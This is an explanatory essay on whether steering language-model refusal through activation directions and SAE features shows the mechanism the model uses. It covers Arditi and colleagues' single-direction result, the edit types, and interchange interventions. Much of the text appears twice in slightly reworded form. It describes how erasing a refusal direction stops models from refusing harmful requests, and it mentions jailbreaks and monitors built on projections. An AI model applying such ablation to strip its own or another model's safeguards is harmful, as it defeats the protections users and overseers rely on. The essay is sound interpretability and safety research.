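# Testing whether steering on refusal features works through the claimed mechanism

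## Refusal steering and the claims drawn from it

Refusal steering is an interpretability technique in which a researcher changes a language model's internal activations while it runs and observes whether it refuses more or fewer requests. The change is often a single vector added to the activations or removed from them, and it often works very well. Many papers conclude that the vector is part of the mechanism that normally determines whether the model refuses. That may well be true of some vectors, but it does not follow from the steering result, and testing it takes a different kind of experiment.

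Language models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. After its first round of training, a base model only continues text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples and on human judgements of its answers, until it follows instructions and declines harmful ones, typically with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry". Fine-tuning adjusts only the model's weights and adds no refusal rule to the program, so whatever separates the requests the model refuses from the ones it answers must be somewhere in the numbers it computes with those weights.

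### The residual stream, directions and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running vector of some thousands of numbers for every token. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + (\text{output of layer } \ell)$$

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, the feed-forward part works on each token separately, and both add their output to the stream. An edit at one layer therefore remains in the input to later layers unless one of them adds something that cancels it. This makes the stream a convenient place to intervene, but a single edit can also reach many parts of the model that have nothing to do with refusal.

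A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the activations. Let $\hat r$ be the direction scaled to length one and $h$ the current activation. Their inner product, $p = \hat r^\top h$, is the activation's projection on the direction, also called the direction's value for that input. If $p$ tends to be high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, an outside observer can use it to tell the two apart, but this doesn't show that any later layer does the same.

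Directions usually come from a contrast that a researcher has chosen, but they can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of values $z$, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, $\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant and each feature $i$ has its own decoder direction $d_i$. The SAE is trained to rebuild activations accurately from few active features. The SAE in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) represents each state with 50 of 32,768 candidate features. The features that best separate refusals from wrong answers include a first-person feature, one for deferential officialese and one for apology. People name features after looking at the text on which they are active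 or the words they promote, so a name like "apology" is based on correlation.

### Four edits

Most of the steering literature uses one of four edits. In the table, $\alpha$, $q$ and $c$ are numbers the experimenter chooses.

| Edit | New activation | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a scaled vector | $h' = h + \alpha \hat r$ | $p + \alpha$ |
| Projecting the direction out (ablation) | $h' = h - p\,\hat r$ | $0$ |
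| Setting the projection | $h' = h + (q - p)\,\hat r$ | $q$ |
| Clamping an SAE feature | $h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$ | $c$ requested for feature $i$ |

Mathematically, the first two edits are special cases of the third, with $q = p + \alpha$ and $q = 0$, but they are quite different experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is about 10 on harmful requests and about 4 on harmless ones. Adding 20 raises $p$ on harmless requests to about 24, a value that no ordinary input produces. Projecting the direction out sets $p$ to 0 for both groups. Neither group normally has that value, and it may not represent "harmless" or "no information" in the network. Setting the projection to 10 on a harmless request gives it the value of a typical harmful one. Only this last edit stays within the direction's natural range, the values it takes on unedited inputs.

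Addition also preserves the differences between inputs, because it shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas ablation and setting remove those differences. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, stress that addition, ablation and replacement with an observed value are different interventions on the same representation, and that a conclusion holds only for the intervention actually run.

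In the clamping procedure from *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), the SAE encodes the activation, the experimenter overwrites the chosen feature with a constant $c$, and the decoded result is passed to the next component in place of the original activation. For the decoder above, that result is $\hat h + (c - z_i)d_i$, whereas the formula in the table has $h$ in place of $\hat h$. The difference, $h - \hat h$, is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and omitting it changes the next component's input even when $c$ equals the feature's existing value. An experimenter who uses the full reconstruction should therefore check how it affects refusal when no feature is edited. Because features overlap, neither version guarantees that encoding the edited activation again would give $c$. Che and Li report the value they achieved after this second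 encoding.

### The single-direction result of 2024

The modern literature on refusal steering starts from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024). They studied 13 open chat models from several developers, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

They found their direction by a method called difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and on a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at the same place each time, average within each set, and subtract:

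$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h(x)$$

Along the unit vector $\hat r$, the harmful average exceeds the harmless average by $\hat r^\top r$, the length of $r$. Adding $r$ at its own length to harmless activations therefore makes their average projection onto $\hat r$ equal to that of the harmful activations. This does not establish what $r$ represents, because $r$ reflects everything that differs on average between the two sets of instructions: the harmfulness of one set, the model's upcoming refusal, and any difference in subject matter or tone that the person who assembled the sets failed to balance.

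Each combination of layer and token position gives its own difference vector, so Arditi and colleagues had many candidates per model. They tested how well each one could increase and decrease refusal on held-out instructions, and picked one that did both well while disturbing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. This is a sensible way to find a good steering vector, but a search that selects for control over refusal will tend to find a vector that has it. The vector's later success on fresh prompts shows that this control generalises, but adds little to the case that the model computes refusal with that vector.

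In the two main experiments, adding the direction made all 13 models refuse harmless instructions, and erasing it from the residual stream stopped them from refusing harmful ones. The paper describes the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, which the title summarizes as "mediated".

In the stricter sense used in causal analysis, a variable mediates the effect of a cause when the cause changes the variable and that change produces the outcome. For refusal, this would mean that a harmful request raises the projection from its harmless value to its harmful value, and that this rise causes the model to refuse. Addition comes fairly close to testing this, because Arditi and colleagues added the vector at its original length instead of searching for a strength that worked. But the resulting shift matches the natural difference between harmless and harmful requests only on average,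 and only at the layer and token position where they measured the vector. They added it at every token position, and at other positions the same shift may push the projection well outside its usual range. Erasure is further from the strict sense because it sets the projection to zero, whether or not zero is a typical value for harmless requests.

An appendix to the paper compares erasing the direction with subtracting it. Both edits can lower refusal, but subtraction pushes the activations of harmless inputs, whose projections onto the direction are already low, away from anything the model ordinarily produces. The two edits are therefore not interchangeable ways of "removing the refusal feature."

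The paper's claim about what the direction means is weaker than its title suggests. According to its limitations section, "refusal direction" is a functional label for what the vector does when someone edits it, and the vector might represent harm or danger. An appendix shows that the direction already separates harmful from harmless instructions in base models, before any fine-tuning for refusal. At least part of what it tracks therefore predates that fine-tuning, which may have connected an existing representation of harm to refusal. In that case, the vector could still be part of the mechanism that produces refusal, but at an earlier step than its name implies.

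Later papers mostly repeat the simple claim that a single direction mediates refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, says the 2024 work established this through its ablation and addition experiments, then discusses work that complicates the claim. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also treats the mechanism as established. It computes a new direction, uses addition and removal as sanity checks that the direction "behaves as expected", and then measures how closely the model's activations on different question formats align with it. It computes this direction by contrasting prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, whereas Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful with harmless instructions. The two definitions agree only to the extent that the model refuses all the harmful prompts and no others, and "refusal" is a more accurate name for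 a direction based on the model's behaviour than for one based on the content of the request.

The refusal direction is also not unique. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports geometrically distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, and steering along any of them has much the same effect.

### What a steering success can support

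Someone who reports that steering changed refusal may be making any of three claims, which Che and Li call control, sufficiency and use. Control is the weakest of the three and means that editing the direction changes refusal. Sufficiency is stronger. It means that the direction's ordinary values account for the difference between refusing and complying, so giving a harmless request the value of a harmful one, and changing nothing else, would produce a refusal. Use means that the model's own decision passes through the direction, so when the model refuses a harmful request without steering, it does so because of the direction's value. Che and Li also describe a claim weaker than these, association, which means that the feature takes different values in the two conditions.

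Either the second or the third claim can be true without the other. If several components of the network carry the same signal, one of them may be enough to produce a refusal even though the model barely depends on it, because the others can still produce the refusal when it is missing. Conversely, the model may need a component that cannot produce a refusal by itself.

It is tempting to think that a successful addition together with a successful ablation settles all three. A toy model shows that it doesn't. Keep the invented numbers from above, with $p$ near 10 on harmful requests and near 4 on harmless ones. Let the network also contain a separate harm signal $H$, equal to 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. And let the model refuse under either of two conditions:

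- $H = 1$ and $p$ is above 2
- $p$ is above 20, whatever $H$ is

Adding 20 to $p$ on a harmless request raises it to 24, and the model refuses. Erasing the direction on a harmful request lowers $p$ to 0, and the model complies. Both halves of the classic demonstration succeed, and $p$ correlates perfectly with refusal. But if a harmless request is given the harmful value of 10, the model still complies, since $H$ is 0. If a harmful request is given the harmless value of 4, the model still refuses. All the information about harm travels through $H$, and the direction affects refusal only at values that ordinary inputs never reach.

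Real networks may not look like this, and the toy addition is far larger than the gap between the two groups, whereas the vector in the 2024 paper was not, at the place where it was measured. Still, researchers often tune the strength according to the results. For each model, Joad and colleagues search a small set of strengths for the smallest that yields at least 90 percent refusal on harmful prompts while keeping refusals of benign prompts below a threshold. That criterion is based only on behaviour, so a strength that meets it may lie inside the natural range or far outside it.

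Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the problem in general terms by sorting questions about models according to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual), with refusal as their running example. If activations at a layer predict refusal, that shows only that refusal is decodable from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the intervention has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals). A counterfactual question, on the top rung, concerns a single case: given a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded, what change to the activations would have made the model refuse?

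One of Joshi and colleagues' case studies is about steering. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations, for some steering vector $v$, shows that the distribution of outputs varies with $\alpha$. Authors then often make the different claim that the model "has a refusal variable", meaning that $v$ corresponds to an internal variable through which the model computes its response. Joshi and colleagues list ways the outputs could vary with $\alpha$ without this second claim being true. The vector may combine several concepts, other vectors may have the same effect, or the edit may exploit shortcuts that play no part in the model's natural computation. To support the second claim, they ask for evidence that the effect transfers to other kinds of prompt, that it is specific, and ideally that the vector fits into a causal abstraction, a simple causal model that responds to interventions as the network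 does. The standard tool for checking this fit is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with the value it had on another input.

The argument would matter less if only one direction in a model could steer refusal, because finding it would at least narrow the search. But the eleven directions of Joad and colleagues all raise refusal when added, although typical pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). They may work through a shared component or through different routes to the same behaviour, and steering with each of them can't settle which. An SAE feature can likewise pass a steering test without being the variable on which the model's refusals depend. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures a feature's steerability by how strongly it must be amplified to shift the refusal rate by ten percentage points.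 This threshold is above the three or four points by which refusal varied with prompt phrasing in pilot runs, and the experiment discarded repetitive or incoherent outputs, but neither precaution tests whether the model's refusals normally depend on the feature.

The usual way of scoring refusal doesn't help with this either. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steers a Qwen3 model with the stated aim of making it refuse every request, harmful or harmless, and counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is fine as a test of control, but the second and third claims were about distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that refuses everything no longer does that.

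Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. I would not rely too much on that figure.

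## Refusal steering and the claims drawn from it

In refusal steering, a researcher changes a language model's internal activations while it runs and observes whether it refuses more or fewer requests. The change is often as simple as adding or removing one vector, and in many cases it works very well. Many papers conclude that the vector is part of the mechanism that determines whether the model refuses when it isn't being steered. That may well be true of some vectors, but it does not follow from the steering result, and testing it takes a different kind of experiment.

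A base model, which has had only its first round of training, just continues text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on chosen examples and on human judgements of its answers, until it follows instructions and declines harmful ones, typically with a stock opening such as "I'm sorry". Fine-tuning only adjusts the model's weights and doesn't add a refusal rule to the program, so whatever separates the requests the model refuses from the ones it answers must be somewhere in the numbers it computes with those weights.

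### The residual stream, directions and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps a running vector of some thousands of numbers for every token. Each layer reads this vector and adds its own result to it:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + (\text{output of layer } \ell)$$

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. The attention part of a layer brings in information from earlier tokens, the feed-forward part works on each token separately, and both add their output to the stream. An edit at one layer therefore persists through later layers unless one of them cancels it. This makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene, but it also means a single edit can reach many components that have nothing to do with refusal.

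A direction is a fixed vector in the same space as the current activation $h$. If $\hat r$ is the direction scaled to length one, the activation's projection on it is the inner product $p = \hat r^\top h$, also called the direction's value for that input. If $p$ tends to be high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones, an outside observer can use it to tell the two apart, but this doesn't show whether any later layer does the same.

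Directions usually come from a contrast that a researcher has chosen, but they can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of values $z$, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum, $\hat h = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$, where $b$ is a constant and each feature $i$ has its own decoder direction $d_i$. Training rewards accurate rebuilding from few active features. The SAE in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for example, represents each activation with 50 of 32,768 candidate features. The features that best separate refusals from wrong answers include a first-person feature, one for deferential officialese and one for apology. People name features after looking at the text on which they are active or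 the words they promote, so a name like "apology" is based on correlation.

### Four edits

Most of the steering literature uses one of four edits. In the table, $\alpha$, $q$ and $c$ are numbers the experimenter chooses.

| Edit | New activation | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a scaled vector | $h' = h + \alpha \hat r$ | $p + \alpha$ |
| Projecting the direction out (ablation) | $h' = h - p\,\hat r$ | $0$ |
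| Setting the projection | $h' = h + (q - p)\,\hat r$ | $q$ |
| Clamping an SAE feature | $h' = h + (c - z_i)\,d_i$ | $c$ requested for feature $i$ |

Addition and ablation are mathematically special cases of setting the projection, with $q = p + \alpha$ and $q = 0$, but they are quite different as experiments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $p$ is about 10 on harmful requests and about 4 on harmless ones. Adding 20 moves the harmless requests to 24, a value that no ordinary input produces. Ablation moves both groups to 0, which is also a value neither group has, and the network may not treat 0 as "harmless" or as "no information". Setting the projection to 10 on a harmless request gives it the value of a typical harmful one, which is within the direction's natural range, the values it takes on unedited inputs.

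Addition also preserves the differences between inputs, because it shifts them all by the same amount, whereas ablation and setting remove those differences. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) stress that addition, ablation and replacement with an observed value are different interventions, and that a conclusion holds only for the intervention actually run.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) clamps a feature by encoding the activation with the SAE, overwriting the feature's value with a constant $c$, and decoding the edited list. The result replaces the original activation as input to the next component. For the decoder above, that result is $\hat h + (c - z_i)d_i$, whereas the table has $h + (c - z_i)d_i$. The two differ by $h - \hat h$, the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and dropping it changes what the model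 receives even when $c$ equals the feature's existing value. An experimenter who uses the full reconstruction should therefore check how it affects refusal when no feature is edited. Neither version guarantees that encoding the edited activation again would give the feature the value $c$, which is why Che and Li encode it again and report the value they achieved.

### The single-direction result of 2024

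The modern literature on refusal steering starts with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024). They studied 13 open chat models ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

They found their direction by a method called difference-in-means. Run the model on a set of harmful instructions and on a set of harmless ones, record the residual stream at the same place each time, average within each set, and subtract:

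$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\,\in\,\text{harmless}} h(x)$$

Along the unit vector $\hat r$, the harmful average exceeds the harmless average by $\hat r^\top r$, which is the length of $r$. Adding $r$, unscaled, to harmless activations therefore moves their average projection exactly onto the harmful average. However, $r$ captures everything that differs on average between the two sets of instructions, including their harmfulness, the model's upcoming refusal, and any difference in subject matter or tone that the person who assembled the sets failed to balance, so the method does not guarantee what $r$ means.

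Each layer and token position gives its own difference vector, so Arditi and colleagues had many candidates per model. They chose one by testing, on held-out instructions, how well each candidate increased and decreased refusal while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. This is a sensible way to find a steering vector, but a vector chosen this way is likely to control refusal simply because it was selected for that. Its later success on new prompts shows that the control generalises, but adds little evidence that the model computes refusal with that vector.

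In the main experiments, adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, and erasing it from the residual stream stopped them from refusing harmful ones. Both results held across the 13 models, and Arditi and colleagues described the direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal. The word "mediated" in their title summarizes the two results.

In the stricter sense used in causal analysis, a variable mediates the effect of a cause when the cause changes the variable and that change produces the outcome. For refusal, this would mean that a harmful request raises the projection from its value on harmless requests to its value on harmful ones, and that this rise makes the model refuse. The addition experiment comes fairly close to testing this, because Arditi and colleagues added the vector at its own length instead of searching for a strength that worked. However,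 this matches natural values only on average, and only at the layer and token position where they had measured the vector. They added it at every token position, and at the others it may push the projection well outside its usual values. Erasure is further from testing mediation in this sense, because it sets the projection to zero whether or not any ordinary request has a value near zero.

Erasing the refusal direction and subtracting it can both lower refusal, and both could be described as "removing the refusal feature." But a comparison in the paper's appendix shows that they affect harmless inputs differently. These inputs already have low projections onto the direction, so subtracting it pushes their activations away from anything the model ordinarily produces.

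Arditi and colleagues use "refusal direction" to describe what the vector does when someone edits it, and they allow that it might represent harm or danger. They report in another appendix that the direction is already present in base models, before any fine-tuning for refusal, which gives this possibility some support. At least part of what the direction tracks therefore predates the refusal behaviour, and fine-tuning may have connected an existing representation of harm to refusal. In that case the vector could still be part of the computation that leads to refusal, but at an earlier step than its name implies.

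Later papers mostly repeat the short version of the claim, that a single direction mediates refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, says the 2024 work established this, then discusses work that complicates it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) also treats the mechanism as established. It computes a new direction, adds and removes it as sanity checks, and then measures how closely the model's activations on various questions align with it. It also defines the direction slightly differently, contrasting prompts the model refused with prompts it did not refuse, whereas Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful instructions with harmless ones. The two definitions match only to the extent that the model refuses all the harmful prompts and no others.

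The refusal direction is also not unique. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found geometrically distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, but steering along any of them had much the same effect.

### What a steering success can support

Someone who reports that steering changed refusal may be making any of three claims, which Che and Li call control, sufficiency and use. Control is the most modest and means that editing the direction changes refusal. Sufficiency is more ambitious and means that the direction's ordinary values are enough to make the difference between refusing and complying, so that giving a harmless request the value of a harmful one, and changing nothing else, would produce a refusal. Use means that when the model refuses a harmful request without any intervention, it does so because of the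 direction's value. Che and Li also define a weaker claim, association, which holds when the feature merely takes different values for harmful and harmless requests.

A component of the network may be sufficient to produce a refusal even if the model barely uses it. This can happen when several components carry the same signal, because the others still produce the refusal when that one is missing. Refusals may also depend on a component that cannot produce a refusal by itself.

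It is tempting to think that a successful addition together with a successful ablation settles everything. A toy model shows that it doesn't. Keep the invented numbers from above, with $p$ near 10 on harmful requests and near 4 on harmless ones. Let the network also contain a separate harm signal $H$, equal to 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones. And let the model refuse under either of two conditions:

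- $H = 1$ and $p$ is above 2
- $p$ is above 20, whatever $H$ is

Adding 20 to $p$ on a harmless request raises it to 24, and the model refuses. Erasing the direction on a harmful request lowers $p$ to 0, and the model complies. Both parts of the classic demonstration succeed, and $p$ also tracks refusal perfectly. But the model still complies with a harmless request when $p$ is set to 10, the value for harmful requests, because $H$ is 0. It also still refuses a harmful request when $p$ is set to 4, the value for harmless requests. All the information about harm travels through $H$, and the direction affects whether the model refuses only at values of $p$ that ordinary inputs never reach.

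Real networks may not resemble the toy example. The vector added there is more than three times as long as the gap between the two groups, whereas Arditi and colleagues' vector was exactly as long as the gap at the place where they measured it. But researchers often choose the steering strength by its results. Joad and colleagues, for example, search a small set of strengths for the smallest that yields at least 90 percent refusal on harmful prompts while keeping refusals of benign prompts below a threshold. That criterion depends only on behaviour, so a strength that meets it may be inside the natural range or far outside it.

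Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the problem in general terms by sorting questions about models according to Judea Pearl's causal ladder, whose rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Refusal is their running example. If activations at a layer predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that one has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold on new jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals). The counterfactual rung concerns single cases, such as what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded.

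One of Joshi and colleagues' case studies is about steering. Adding $\alpha v$ to the activations, for some steering vector $v$, shows that the distribution of outputs varies with $\alpha$. Researchers then often write that the model "has a refusal variable", which means that $v$ corresponds to an internal variable through which the model computes its response. Joshi and colleagues point out that a vector can control the output without corresponding to such a variable. It may combine several concepts, other vectors may have the same effect, or the edit may exploit shortcuts that the model doesn't use in its natural computation. They therefore ask for evidence that the effect transfers to other kinds of prompt, that it is specific, and ideally that the vector fits into a causal abstraction, a simple causal model that responds to interventions as the network does. The standard way to check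 this fit is the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with the value it had on another input.

The argument matters more because several directions can change a model's refusals, so finding one does less to narrow the search. The eleven directions of Joad and colleagues all raise refusal when added, although typical pairs have a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 a right angle). They may work through a shared component or through different routes to the same behaviour, and their success at steering doesn't show which. Tests on SAE features have the same limit. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) measures a feature's steerability by the strength at which amplifying it shifts the refusal rate by ten percentage points. That threshold is above the three or four points by which refusal varied with the phrasing of prompts in pilot runs, and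 a filter removed outputs that had become repetitive or incoherent. Still, a feature can pass such a test without being the variable that normally determines whether the model refuses.

The usual way of scoring refusal doesn't test sufficiency or use either. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) steers a Qwen3 model with the stated aim of making it refuse every request, harmful or harmless, and counts a response as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This is an adequate test of whether steering controls refusal, but sufficiency and use are claims about how the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and a model that refuses everything no longer makes that distinction.

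Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure how often the wording of interpretability papers overstates the evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half of the claims could be read as saying more than the method had shown. They graded claims largely by their verbs, counting words like "mediates" and "encodes" as strong. Some of those papers may have been following the habits of the field, and the researchers blame immature terminology more than unreliable findings.

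A direction that has been well tested for steering is probably enough for someone who only wants more refusals on familiar kinds of prompt, even if it isn't the variable the model uses to refuse. But the model does need to use the direction if someone monitors the projection to tell what the model is about to do, or relies on the direction to predict how the model will respond to an unfamiliar jailbreak. If refusals instead depend on something like $H$ in the toy example, monitoring and prediction will both give wrong answers, even when steering works well.

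When an edit changes refusal, there are three possible explanations to test. The first is a magnitude effect, where the edit is so large that it would have changed the model's behaviour whatever the feature represented. The second is an off-target effect, where the edit alters something else, such as the model's understanding of the request or its fluency, and refusal changes as a by-product. The third is mechanism transfer, where the edit changes the variable the model naturally uses, through its natural pathway. More than one of these can hold for the same edit, since a vector can represent the model's own variable and still be added at ten times its normal size.

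## Interchange interventions and what they test

In steering, the experimenter picks the feature's new value, so an edit can succeed only because the value is extreme. An interchange intervention instead uses a value the model itself produced. The experimenter runs the network on one input, called the base, and overwrites an internal value with the one it had on another input, called the source. The later layers then run as usual. If the base is a harmless request and the source a harmful one, the feature gets a value that a real harmful request produced, so an edit that works only because of its size should now fail. Much of the literature calls this activation patching.

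To interpret the result, we need to know what the swap should do if the feature really is the variable in question. Causal abstraction provides this standard, and *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) turned it into a procedure for neural networks. A researcher writes down a small causal model that might explain the network's behaviour, looks for places in the network that could hold the model's variables, and swaps values at those places to see whether the network responds as the causal model does.

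### A small causal model of refusal

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Four variables are enough for a simple hypothesis about refusal:

- $R$, the request
- $H$, harm recognised, which is 1 if $R$ is harmful and 0 otherwise
- $D$, the decision, which equals $H$
- $Y$, the reply, which is a refusal if $D = 1$ and an answer to $R$ if $D = 0$

Calling a direction the network's refusal variable means, roughly, that the direction's value plays the role of $H$ or $D$. If the base request is harmless and the source request is harmful, setting $H$ to its source value in the causal model makes $D$ equal to 1, and the reply becomes a refusal. The network should therefore also refuse when the experimenter runs the harmless request with the direction set to its value from the harmful one. If the two requests are swapped, $H$ becomes 0 and the network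 should answer the harmful request.

It matters that the hypothesis predicts an answer to the base request, because the overwritten activation might carry the entire request and not just its harmfulness. If it does, copying it from a harmful source into a harmless base would still produce a refusal, as the hypothesis predicts. But copying it from a harmless source into a harmful base would make the network answer the source request instead of the base request. A scorer that only looks for stock refusal phrases would miss this failure, because it would record "no refusal" whichever request the network answered.

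We also can't yet distinguish $H$ from $D$ under this hypothesis, because they always have the same value. We need inputs on which they differ. Suppose some requests come with a jailbreak that works, and $D$ is 1 only when the request is harmful and has no jailbreak. A jailbroken harmful request then has $H = 1$ and $D = 0$. Copying $H$ from this request into an ordinary harmless one should cause a refusal, whereas copying $D$ should leave the answer unchanged.

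### What has to match

Geiger and colleagues explain the matching condition in their 2021 paper with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes $x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. With a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 5, 6), swapping the intermediate sum in the causal model gives $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$. If $L$ holds the sum, copying the activation at $L$ from the source run should also make the network output 12. If $L$ held only $x$, the output would be 9. If the network made no use of $L$, the output would still be 6, and if $L$ carried all three numbers, it would be 15. The output therefore shows whether the network uses $L$ and what kind of information $L$ passes on.

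The general definition needs an alignment, which assigns each variable of the causal model its own part of the network and says which activations there correspond to which values of the variable. Write $\tau$ for this translation, $\mathcal N$ for the network and $\mathcal A$ for the causal model. Then $\mathcal A$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal N$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $i$ that has a translation,

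$$\tau\big(\mathcal N_i(x)\big) = \mathcal A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

The experimenter must get the same result whether they intervene in the network and then translate the outcome into the terms of the causal model, or translate first and then make the corresponding intervention in the causal model.

A steering result bears on the hypothesis only if the intervention has a translation in the causal model. *Causal Abstraction*, a general theory by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025), constructs $\tau$ for internal variables by running inputs through both systems. If a harmful request produces a certain activation at the aligned place, $\tau$ maps that activation to $H = 1$, because $H$ is 1 for that request in the causal model. An activation that no input produces, like the projection of 24 in the earlier invented example, corresponds to no intervention in the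 causal model, so a refusal at 24 neither supports the hypothesis nor counts against it.

Geiger and colleagues conclude in their 2023 paper that a successful interchange analysis implies that one can control the network, but not the reverse. As an extreme case, they describe an activation that has the same value on every possible input. Steering might change the output by moving the activation to a new value, while an interchange intervention would only replace the value with itself.

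Ablation has a milder version of the same problem, and setting activations to their average over a dataset instead of to zero may not solve it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that both zeros and averages take the network too far from activations it could actually have.

### Interchange accuracy

A real network will rarely match a simple causal model on every swap, so researchers report the proportion of swaps on which the two agree. For a set $P$ of base and source pairs, interchange accuracy is

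$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf 1\Big[\tau\big(\mathcal N^{\,s\to b}\big) = \mathcal A^{\,s\to b}\Big]$$

where $\mathcal N^{\,s\to b}$ is the network's output on base $b$ after the swap from source $s$, $\mathcal A^{\,s\to b}$ is the causal model's, and $\mathbf 1$ counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

This number can be misleading because an activation with no influence on refusal can still score well above zero. Suppose half of the requests are harmful, the network refuses exactly those, and the experimenter pairs requests at random. In half of the pairs, base and source agree on harmfulness, so the causal model predicts that the swap will change nothing, and the activation scores 50 percent. To avoid this, Geiger and colleagues focused in 2021 on "impactful" pairs, where the swap changes the causal model's output. The same activation would score zero on those pairs.

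Their main experiment also shows how much stricter swapping is than decoding. They trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences with several interacting quantifiers and negations. A network based on BERT, an early transformer, reached about 88 percent accuracy, while an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 46 percent. For each intermediate variable in a causal model of the task, they sampled 1,000 examples, made all million possible swaps, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the expected result. For almost all variables, these groups were substantial in BERT and much smaller in the LSTM.

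They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict a variable from the activations. The probes found the variable at nearly every place tested in BERT, but swapping activations worked at only a few. If refusal is similar, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests will be easy to find at many layers, but most of those layers will be poor places to look for the mechanism.

### Learning where a variable sits

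Before swapping anything, an experimenter has to decide where in the network $H$ might be. It may not correspond to any neuron or group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that has only two hidden neurons. It computes the logical AND of two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are 0 or 1:

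$$n_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ,\qquad n_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,\qquad o = n_1 + n_2 - 1.8$$

The network outputs "true" when $o > 0$, which happens only for the input (1, 1). It solves the task perfectly, but the natural hypothesis that $n_1$ stores $x_1$ still fails the interchange test. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping $x_1$ in the causal model gives 1 AND 1, which is true. Swapping $n_1$ in the network gives $o = 0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, so the network outputs "false". The mismatch comes from the choice of coordinates. Rotating the hidden layer back by 20 degrees gives two new coordinates equal to $x_1$ and $x_2$, and swapping the first of these gives $o = 0.08$, so the network outputs "true", as the causal model does.

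The rotation here is an alignment map, a transformation that says where in the network a causal variable is supposed to sit. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduce in that paper, learns such a rotation from data:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number $k$ of dimensions for the variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations $h_b$ and $h_s$.
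3. Rotate both with an orthogonal matrix $Q$, so that each new coordinate can combine many neurons.
4. Copy the first $k$ coordinates from the source into the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Compare its output with what the causal model gives for the same swap, and adjust $Q$ by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

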